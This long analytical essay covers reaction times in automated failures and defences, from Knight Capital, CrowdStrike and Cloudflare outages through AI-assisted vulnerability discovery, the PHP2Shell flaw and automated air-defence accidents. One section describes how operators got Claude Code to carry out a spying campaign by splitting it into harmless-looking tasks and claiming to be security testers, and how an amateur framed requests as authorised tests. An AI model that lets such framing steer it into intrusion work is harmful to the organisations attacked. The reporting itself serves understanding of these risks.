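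Knight's order router, which split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges, ran on eight servers. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, and Knight meant to delete the old code. From 27 July, a technician installed the new version on a few servers at a time but left out the eighth, and nobody checked the installation.

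When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg, a function that should have stopped sending orders once an order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter of completed shares to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending them. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

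Knight's staff had plenty of warning. From 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and reaching it did not stop the router. The router kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off Power Peg there too.

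Knight's staff were on the loop, since they could have disconnected the router at any time, but the firm had no procedure specifying when to do so. If the trades had come at a steady rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented almost nine tenths of them. The firm would have lost some business that morning.

Knight was in a hurry because of the exchange's launch schedule, not the trading race. The SEC had approved the exchange's new programme on 3 July, less than a month before it opened, and a firm that missed the first day risked losing orders to its rivals. A second technician could still have checked eight servers in minutes. An automatic limit would not have slowed trading much, since Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. Installing the software in stages did not help, probably because no orders of the new kind arrived to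 test it until 1 August.

Knight Capital had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally quoted prices from test data. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders. The larger loss in 2012 brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight then combined with a competitor, GETCO. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to have safeguards against such errors.

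### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors a computer for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a small file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed.

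CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But files describing new attack patterns went to every customer at once, and none could delay them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the patterns in this file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The new file specified something there, and the sensor read past the end of its list. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. The company's automatic validator had approved the file on the assumption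 that the sensor supplied 21 values.

Many computers crashed again when they restarted, so they could not download a correction. At first somebody had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file. At fifteen minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were running again a week later. PYMNTS's *Trending* reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones. Hospitals cancelled operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

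Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, defended fast updates before Congress in September 2024. According to the hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), the company sent ten to twelve pattern files a day because threats can change from minute to minute. Intruders were also moving faster from the first computer they entered to others. A customer who waits for a file may be hit by an attack that the file would have caught.

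At about eleven files a day, CrowdStrike would have sent some 40,000 in a decade. One of them caused losses of $5.4 billion, or about $135,000 per file when averaged over all the files. If trying out each file on a few machines first would have prevented most of that loss, then by a rough estimate the delay was worthwhile as long as extra intrusions cost customers less than about $135,000 per file, equivalent to one extra $5 million break-in every three or four days. An hour's delay seems unlikely to allow that many break-ins, though a delay of several days might.

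This file was not urgent. It collected data on possible new attack techniques, and the company had last sent patterns of the same type in April. The attackers' pace also did not explain why the sensor failed to check the length of its own list. The security company Symantec, which faced similar attackers, had begun releasing updates gradually after one of them crashed customers' computers in 2007, as Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing.

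CrowdStrike now tests pattern files on its own machines, releases them in stages and lets customers choose how long to wait, but it still sends them as often as it thinks necessary. The committee asked about a news report in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that the company put speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied the claim.

### A file rebuilt every five minutes

Cloudflare's network sits between millions of websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists the traits to consider. In 2025, a database rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to servers around the world.

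On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare engineers changed a database's access permissions, and the query that built the list of traits for the company's bot-detection model began to list traits twice. According to Cloudflare (2025), the model normally used about 60 traits and the servers had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that handled web traffic crashed instead of rejecting it. Visitors to many sites that used Cloudflare saw error pages. On Cloudflare's older servers every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots also blocked real people.

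The engineers were changing the database gradually, so at first it produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time, and this strengthened the suspicion. An automatic test detected the problem within minutes of the first errors at about 11:20, but the engineers took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. They stopped the automatic updates at 14:24, manually installed an old file and restored most traffic by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

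In the meantime, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which was also down. Some bypassed the network and so lost its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) urged companies to find out who had approved such emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

Bot operators change tactics quickly, so the file should be refreshed often, but a bad file should not be able to stop all traffic. If the servers had kept the previous file, they would have scored bots with information a few minutes or hours old. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing such failures, takes the same view.

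### An off switch nobody had tried

Cloudflare had not finished the safeguards when it broke its network again on 5 December. Two days earlier, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on servers. According to TechInformed, the developers rated its severity 10.0, the maximum. Attackers can exploit such a flaw as soon as they read about it, so Cloudflare had reason to hurry.

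Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) records that a rule to block attacks on the flaw, the most urgent part of the response, was already in place on 2 December. Three days later, engineers were gradually rolling out a change that increased the amount of each request the firewall inspected, so that it would protect more sites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off, but they did this through a system that sent changes to every server within seconds.

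Turning off a rule that ran other rules triggered an old programming error at Cloudflare. The engineers had used the same off switch many times, but never on a rule of this kind. The older servers skipped the rule, then looked for its results and failed when they found none. The failure affected about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled. The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and they had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12.

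Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged that the tool was unnecessary at the time and had no effect on customers' traffic. The engineers could therefore have turned it off gradually too, or left it broken for a while. Hurry may explain why they didn't, but neither option would have helped attackers.

### Repair at human speed

The table compares how the five failures ended.

| Failure | What stopped it | Time until then | Repair that remained |
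|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash (futures) | Automatic pause | 13 minutes | Prices recovered within the hour |
| Knight Capital | Staff | 45 minutes | Selling off unwanted positions |
| CrowdStrike | Staff withdrew the file | 78 minutes | 10 days to restore 99% of sensors |
| Cloudflare, November | Staff replaced the file | About 3 hours | More than 2½ hours |
| Cloudflare, December | Staff reversed the change | 25 minutes | None |

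Schwartau's inequality has a single term for detection, but noticing a problem and understanding it can take very different amounts of time. Cloudflare's automated systems detected both of its failures within minutes, but people took two hours to understand the November one because they first had to rule out an attack. In both outages, security controls meant to keep out intruders also slowed the reaction by keeping some engineers from the tools they needed.

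Most of the damage in these cases was lost money and time. An air-defence system that makes a mistake at this speed can kill people, as American Patriot batteries did when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

A staged release gives people more time by limiting how far a fault can spread. A company sends an update to a small share of machines, watches them for a while, then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the computers that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them and could have stopped there. This works for faults that show up quickly, but a fault like Knight's, which appeared only when a new kind of order arrived, can pass through every stage unnoticed.

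A staged release also needs some users to go first. Cloudflare starts with its own employees, then moves to non-paying customers. CrowdStrike lets customers volunteer, and Meyers recommended that they enrol their test machines. If every customer waited for the others, the early stages would reveal few faults.

Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had finished its safeguards. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out in stages, and software reverses them automatically if errors rise. Releases are still frequent, with one system deployed more than 50 times in a week. Staff also have backup routes into 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using these routes in April. In its plan for this work, Cloudflare had conceded that near-instant deployment, though useful in many cases, was "rarely necessary".

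Both companies therefore had time they had not been using, enough for a machine to test an update on other machines but not for a person to study every update. People now decide in advance how many errors are acceptable, and software applies the limit, so nobody approves each bot file by hand.

Cloudflare's servers should now reject an unreadable bot file and keep the old one. If they have no old file, they let traffic through without bot scores. Most website owners would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away. But an attacker who found a way to make the scoring fail would also get in, so a bank might be safer blocking access to its login page when that happens.

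## AI in attacks on computer networks and in their defence, 2016–2026

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent some updates to every machine at once because attackers can change tactics within minutes. Attackers and defenders have both automated much more of their work since 2016, but unevenly. A program can now find a flaw in widely used software and write a repair in under an hour, but the organisations that run the software often take weeks to install a repair.

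### Machines that find and repair flaws

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven computers competed without human help. Each ran copies of the same programs, which the organisers had written with deliberate flaws. Over almost a hundred rounds of a few minutes each, it had to repair its own copies, keep them running and break into its rivals' copies. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, so none of the seven computers could have defended an ordinary office network.

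Repairs lost points because a program went offline for a round while the computer replaced it, and a repaired program that ran slowly kept losing points afterwards. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, estimated whether each repair was worth the lost points and often left a program unrepaired. It won the first prize of $2 million, although it stopped working properly about halfway through. ForAllSecure then entered it in that week's contest for human hackers at the DEF CON conference, where it finished last.

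In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven systems built around language models searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Besides planted flaws, the systems found 18 that were already in the code.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Written for the contest | Widely used open-source projects |
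| Found | 650 demonstrations of flaws | 54 planted flaws, 18 others |
| Repaired | 421 replacement programs | 43 planted flaws, 11 others |
| Time | Rounds of a few minutes | 45 minutes per repair, on average |
| Cost | First prize $2 million | $152 per task; first prize $4 million |

The 2016 counts look larger partly because several demonstrations could involve the same flaw. A cost of $152 is less than most companies pay a security engineer for half a day.

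In the 2025 contest, a repair counted if it stopped the attack and the software still passed its tests. People who maintain real software also have to consider everyone who relies on the old behaviour. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) illustrates the resulting backlog. The security company, which had come second in the 2025 contest, assigned dozens of engineers to search open-source projects with OpenAI's newest models. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes. Many other findings were still in confidential disclosure. The projects' already busy maintainers had to separate the real flaws from convincing false alarms.

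### Thirty targets at a time

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. The operators split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was testing security for a legitimate company. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times making several requests a second, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

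The model also produced false results, including passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, an essay by the security blogger flyingpenguin, points out that Anthropic detected the campaign, identified the culprits and wrote the report, which nobody else has corroborated. The essay offers, as a better example, the more modest case of an amateur in Addis Ababa who broke into at least fourteen companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex. The research group OALABS published the amateur's complete session logs in June 2026. The amateur had a consumer subscription, presented each request as an authorised test, and used models well behind the best available at the time.

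In both cases AI increased how much the attackers could do more than it shortened the time each action took. Nothing in either account depended on acting a few seconds before a defender. Suppose a company's defences stop 99 attempts out of 100. If people make ten attempts a year, the company has a break-in about once a decade. If software makes a thousand, it has about ten a year, even though no single attack is faster or cleverer.

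AI also changed what attackers could do with public information. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, cites research in which AI quickly reproduced hundreds of known flaws from public descriptions. When a software maker publishes a repair, it has to describe the problem to some extent, and anyone can compare the old code with the new. Turning that information into an attack used to take skill and days of work. The essay argues that AI agents already rivalled elite human hackers and could automate an attack from start to finish, far beyond what the machines of 2016 could do.

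Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for finding flaws in early 2026, to roughly forty approved organisations. But a developer can restrict access only to its own models. According to flyingpenguin, the security company AISLE reproduced the best-known of Mythos's discoveries with eight openly downloadable models, one of which cost eleven cents per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it, so the restriction probably did give defenders some extra time. It did not affect the amateur in Addis Ababa, who used models that anyone could pay for.

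### Four different clocks

Security companies publish several speed figures, and news reports often treat them as if they measured the same thing.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Intruder gets into a first machine | Intruder reaches a second machine | 29 minutes on average in 2025; fastest 27 seconds |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | One criminal group gets in | A second group takes over | Median 22 seconds |
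| Time undetected (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | Somebody notices | Median 14 days |
| Time-to-exploit (Zero Day Clock) | A flaw becomes public | First known attack | Unreliable for recent flaws |

CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminal intrusions, the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine, was 98 minutes in 2021 and has fallen every year since, to 84, 62, 48 and now 29 minutes. The average covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and in which the intruder reached a second machine. If better barriers trapped more of the slow intruders on the first machine, the average would fall even if no intruder had become faster. The 27-second breakout time comes from a single intrusion. Reaching a second machine does little harm by itself, and a company that reacts after an hour may still prevent the theft of its files.

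Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, saw hand-offs between criminal groups in only 9 percent of its cases. Two groups cannot negotiate a sale in 22 seconds, so the first group's software was probably installing the second group's tools under a standing arrangement. The 22-second figure is good evidence of automation among criminals, but it is little help in estimating how long a victim has to respond.

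The median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, while breakout times fell. Both trends can occur together because an intruder can spread within minutes and then stay quiet for weeks, especially a spy who wants to keep reading email.

The Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks how soon attackers use newly disclosed flaws, is biased towards short times for recent flaws. If five flaws become public on the same day and attackers first use them after 2, 10, 100, 400 and 700 days, the median is 100 days. But after 60 days, only the first two attacks are known, and their median is 6 days. Flaws from 2026 are at that early stage, so their median would look shorter than that of flaws from 2020 even if attackers had not changed. It would be fairer to compare the share of each year's flaws that attackers used within, say, 30 days of disclosure.

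The trend also reflects only known attacks. Companies now run many more decoy servers, which exist only to record attacks, so they catch early attempts that would have gone unnoticed ten years ago. Both problems exaggerate the trend, though neither rules it out. WordPress, the most common software for building websites, released a fix for a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, and attackers began probing sites within hours, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

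### A secret that lasted 67 days

The security company Wiz estimates that about 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. If PHP hit an error at certain moments, it could keep using memory that it should have discarded. In some conditions, an attacker could exploit this to run programs on a website's server without logging in.

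According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while repairing something that an outside audit had found. Nobody could show that an attacker could use it. The security team worked on several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure.

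An expert working with an AI model proved in less than two weeks that the flaw was dangerous, something the PHP team had suspected for two years but could not prove. The security firm Calif began to audit PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, used his knowledge of old PHP bugs to direct the search, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped to interpret failed tests and suggest the next experiment. Austin warns that a generic request to a model will not uncover every flaw.

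The foundation made the repair its top priority, and everyone involved agreed to an embargo, meaning they would say nothing until the repair was ready. The embargo held for about two months and failed in several places during the last week.

| Date in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an apparent attempt to use the flaw |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start circulating online; PHP brings the release forward by a day |
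| 21st, 02:00–08:00 | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes repaired copies of PHP too early |
| 21st, 14:00 | PHP publishes the repairs |

Calif also posted a video of the attack by mistake, and copies spread after the firm removed it. Popular AI notes that the early attempt on 17 October came before any of the public leaks, so the leaks cannot explain it. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites* reported that researchers had identified the weakness before hackers could exploit it, which was probably true in August, but some hackers seem to have known about it by late October.

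Secrecy was the main protection for most of these websites. If the attempt on 17 October was genuine, P was 67 days. D was zero because the defenders already knew about the flaw, but they took 71 days to publish a repair, and R also includes the time each website then needed to install it. The defence was therefore too slow even for a website that updated within a minute.

Researchers often give software makers about 90 days before publishing a flaw, so 71 days was not slow by the usual standard. But an embargo protects defenders "only until someone else finds the same bug", as Amazon put it in a comment quoted in *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a security company's newsletter. The simultaneous reports from Calif and OpenAI are weaker evidence of that risk than they seem, because both were examining PHP for the same programme. Still, Wiz found more ways to exploit the flaw within two weeks,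 and criminals can rent some of the same models.

### Switching the website off

The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took websites offline, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Cybersecurity agencies in Europe and Asia had urged website owners to update immediately or disconnect. News organisations and other institutions also disconnected. Most did so as a precaution, so the number of websites taken offline does not measure how many were breached.

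Taking servers off the network was a way to leave the contest, and it worked in the sense that nobody can break into a server that is offline. As a rough example, if an online shop takes in €20,000 a day and a break-in would cost it €500,000, closing for a day is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 4 percent. The threshold is far lower for a ministry's information pages, which people can read tomorrow instead. A hospital's appointment system might have to stay up even at a much higher risk.

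Closing a site does not remove the need for a repair, so the cost also depends on how long the owner must wait for one. On 21 October, website owners knew that a repair was hours away or already out. If they had needed to wait two weeks, the shop would have lost €280,000, and closing would have made sense only if the chance of a break-in over that time was above 56 percent.

With hindsight, most shops that stayed open took a reasonable risk. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity shortly after the release, but most of it seems to have failed. By 26 October, decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Successful attacks were hard to find. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company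 Perplexity, recorded 35 on decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaw to an attack on a European government agency.

Wiz had warned that AI removes the old difficulty of adapting an attack to each version of PHP. In the first week, some difficulty seems to have remained, at least for the people who were trying. Trail of Bits had an unreleased version of the attack that its chief executive described as working on standard servers under load, so the limit was probably the attackers' skill or access to models rather than PHP itself. A few skilled attackers who chose their targets did more than the thousands of automatic attempts. Two days after SC Media UK's account, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls through the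 flaws, with targets in four countries, and had got into a network connected to the US government.

### Four hours of sleep

Very few people handled the repair of software that runs on most of the world's websites. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that Daniel Scherzer, a developer the PHP Foundation had hired in September, published the code changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep. The foundation's staff had been working around the clock and through weekends.

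PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Between July and October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and rejected more than 100 reports that were wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce. It handled about one report a day while also repairing PHP2Shell. The growth of AI-assisted research is a large part of the reason for this volume. AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

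Human judgement was useful here because the choice between possible repairs affected millions of programs that the team did not control. An automatic system that chose badly could have broken many of them, much as a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed Windows computers in 2024. The work was slow because too few people were doing it. When the foundation could pay several developers to work on it full time, they did in ten weeks what the team had failed to do in two years. Knowing that the flaw was exploitable helped at least as much, because it ended the argument over whether a repair was worth its side effects.

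The first repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including a gap in the PHP2Shell repair, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. The gap might be due to haste or to the difficulty of the code, which nearly every request to a PHP website passes through.

### Does defence need AI?

In September 2026, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm, published the best-known criticism of the idea of an AI speed race, *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). He disputes security companies' marketing claims that AI has made attackers fast and that only AI can stop them. He argues that attacks were automated long before language models, and that old defences hold off even the fastest ones without AI.

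The history of worms supports him on the first point. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003, so a 27-second breakout is slow by comparison. CrowdStrike's average breakout time was also falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The reply from flyingpenguin is that attackers could use earlier AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, available from June 2021. But Copilot then mostly completed lines of code, and it seems unlikely to have sped up many break-ins to company networks.

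Hutchins's claim that attackers hardly use AI is less well supported. It relies on what he saw in more than a decade of examining criminals' own systems, which readers cannot check. As flyingpenguin complains, he also accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses its figure for AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the same press release and data. In a British government evaluation of Mythos, each successful compromise cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and Hutchins thinks a gang could hire people for less. Flyingpenguin thinks this is the wrong price to use, because criminals could not buy Mythos and would use something cheaper. The amateur in Addis Ababa, for example, got into fourteen companies with an ordinary subscription.

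Among other defences, Hutchins recommends dividing a network into separate parts, giving every computer a different administrator password, changing passwords regularly and automatically quarantining suspicious machines. The first two lengthen P. An intruder who takes over the sales department's machines still has to break into the payroll department's, and one who steals one computer's password can't use it to reach the next. Neither measure depends on recognising the attack, so both also work against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

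Automatic quarantine is different because it acts at machine speed without human involvement. Hutchins therefore objects to AI in defence, and to the sales pitch for it, but accepts automation. A company that follows his advice still cannot safely switch its quarantine off, so it is locked into machine speed, though with simple rules that its staff can read and test.

The time inequality shows where each side of the dispute is right. If a divided network holds off an attacker for ten hours, as the stronger barriers did in the earlier example, an analyst has time to respond by hand, as Hutchins would expect. The table covers weaker networks, with all times in minutes and breakout time as P. It again assumes that the analyst needs 40 minutes, and that the alarm takes five minutes and software isolates a machine in one.

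| Case | P | D | R | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout, analyst | 29 | 5 | 40 | −16 |
| Average breakout, automatic isolation | 29 | 5 | 1 | +23 |
| Fastest breakout, automatic isolation | 0.45 | 5 | 1 | −5.55 |
| Average breakout, nobody notices for 14 days | 29 | 20,160 | 1 | −20,132 |

The security companies are right that in the average intrusion, software responds in time and an analyst does not. Against the fastest intruders, however, automatic isolation works only if the alarm is almost instant, and a company that reacts to every faint signal within seconds will keep disconnecting its own staff. Fast reactions also do not help when nobody notices an intrusion for two weeks. AI might help there by recognising patterns that people and simple rules miss, which would reduce D. The claim that defenders need AI is therefore more convincing for detection than for speed.

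Detection was hard in the PHP case as well. Amazon published the six internet addresses behind the early attempts, and *Reputation Radar #17* checked them against its own database, which listed none as malicious. Most belonged to rented servers or to services that hide their users' addresses, both of which many legitimate users also rely on. A program that blocked all six within a millisecond would have turned away customers, and the attackers would have returned from another address. Amazon recommended investigating the addresses instead of blocking them, which requires a person or an automated system that can investigate nearly as well.

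### How long repairs take to install

Organisations are also slow at prevention. According to *Reputation Radar #17*, Qualys, a company that scans for flaws, found that website operators had updated about 199,000 of some 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13 percent, within 12 hours of the release. At that pace, updating them all would take more than a year. Updating surely sped up after the first night, and outside scans can miss updated copies because some suppliers repair a program without changing the version number it displays. But attackers had started four days before the release, so hardly anyone updated ahead of them.

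Twelve hours is also a harsh test. Verizon, the American telecoms company, found in its 2024 report on data breaches that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws attackers were known to be using. In October 2026 the US government gave its own agencies three days to repair PHP2Shell. Many commercial websites could not have met that deadline. Some owners rent space from a hosting company, which decides when to update PHP. Others run versions so old that they no longer receive fixes, so the owners have to move to a newer version, which may break the website.

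These delays last days or weeks, so an attacker doesn't need machine speed to exploit them. Someone who read about the flaw in a newspaper, spent a week learning to use it and attacked by hand could still have found millions of unrepaired websites. This is strong evidence for Hutchins's priorities, because shortening a 55-day wait by a month would help most organisations more than cutting their reaction time from 40 minutes to one. It is also evidence against relying on prevention alone, because the delays persist even though security experts have given the same advice about updates since before WannaCry. That attack spread through computers whose owners had left a repair uninstalled for two months.

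One way for defenders to keep up is to let software install fixes automatically. WordPress does this by default for small security releases, so many site owners did not have to do anything in July. A firewall rule that blocks the attack before the flaw is fixed can arrive even sooner. Wordfence sent one to its paying customers on the day WordPress announced the flaw, and scheduled it for users of its free version 30 days later. Attacks started within hours, but a free user who had turned off automatic updates could have waited a month for the rule.

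Installing security updates automatically leaves owners no chance to test them first, so a faulty update can break a great many websites overnight. A small shop with no technical staff gives up little, since nobody there would have tested the update. A bank has engineers who test updates, and its customers suffer if payments stop, so it might reasonably take a day over each one, provided its other defences can hold off attackers for that long.

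## Missile defence, drones and the pace of decisions in war, 1980–2026

A warship's crew may have less than two minutes between first seeing a missile on radar and being hit by it. Militaries began to automate air defence because they had so little time to respond. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), a Washington think tank, the US military started building autonomous functions into its air defences in response to Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers accelerated the work.

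### Ninety seconds

On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun that is its last line of defence, shot it down. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h. American destroyers had previously stopped them at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

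The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile at first. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above it once the missile is about 28 km away. The table shows how long the missile then takes to arrive, with a supersonic missile for comparison.

| Distance from the ship | At 1,100 km/h | At 3,000 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km (first sight) | 92 s | 34 s |
| 12.9 km (8 miles) | 42 s | 15 s |
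| 1.6 km (1 mile) | 5 s | 2 s |

The ship has 50 seconds to hit the slower missile eight miles out, which is the time between the first two rows of the table. An interceptor that averages 800 metres a second takes 16 seconds to get there, so the crew has about 34 seconds to identify the missile, decide and launch. Against the supersonic missile, they would have about two seconds.

The Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, is effective only within about 1.5 km, a distance the Houthi missile covers in five seconds. A sailor who took three seconds to approve the shot would use more than half that time. The gun therefore automatically searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy.

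People make their decision earlier, when they choose the weapon's mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Army's Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system for longer-range missiles, and Phalanx among weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves under defined conditions. A Navy training slide published by the Federation of American Scientists mentions a setting for "auto track/auto engage at command discretion". The captain considers the situation, such as whether friendly aircraft are likely to come near, and the system then assesses each target.

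The situation can change after the captain has set the gun to automatic mode. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in that mode near the battleship USS Missouri. When the battleship released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, the frigate's gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot, a ground-based system, defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where many friendly aircraft fly. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, warned in 1992 that the Army trusted the automatic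 mode too much.

On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot.

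The crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the system would probably have corrected itself if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry blamed several other things too:

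- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification device, which answers radio queries from friendly forces, had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of identification.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

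The American investigation found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that nobody was negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of the cause differ. Hawley writes that after the first accident, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that targets could be checked again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired at the false track, and the missile homed in on White's jet instead.

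The official summary, as told in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes a human decision. Two batteries and a command centre each checked the target and mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. This differs from Hawley's version, in which a person misunderstood the mode.

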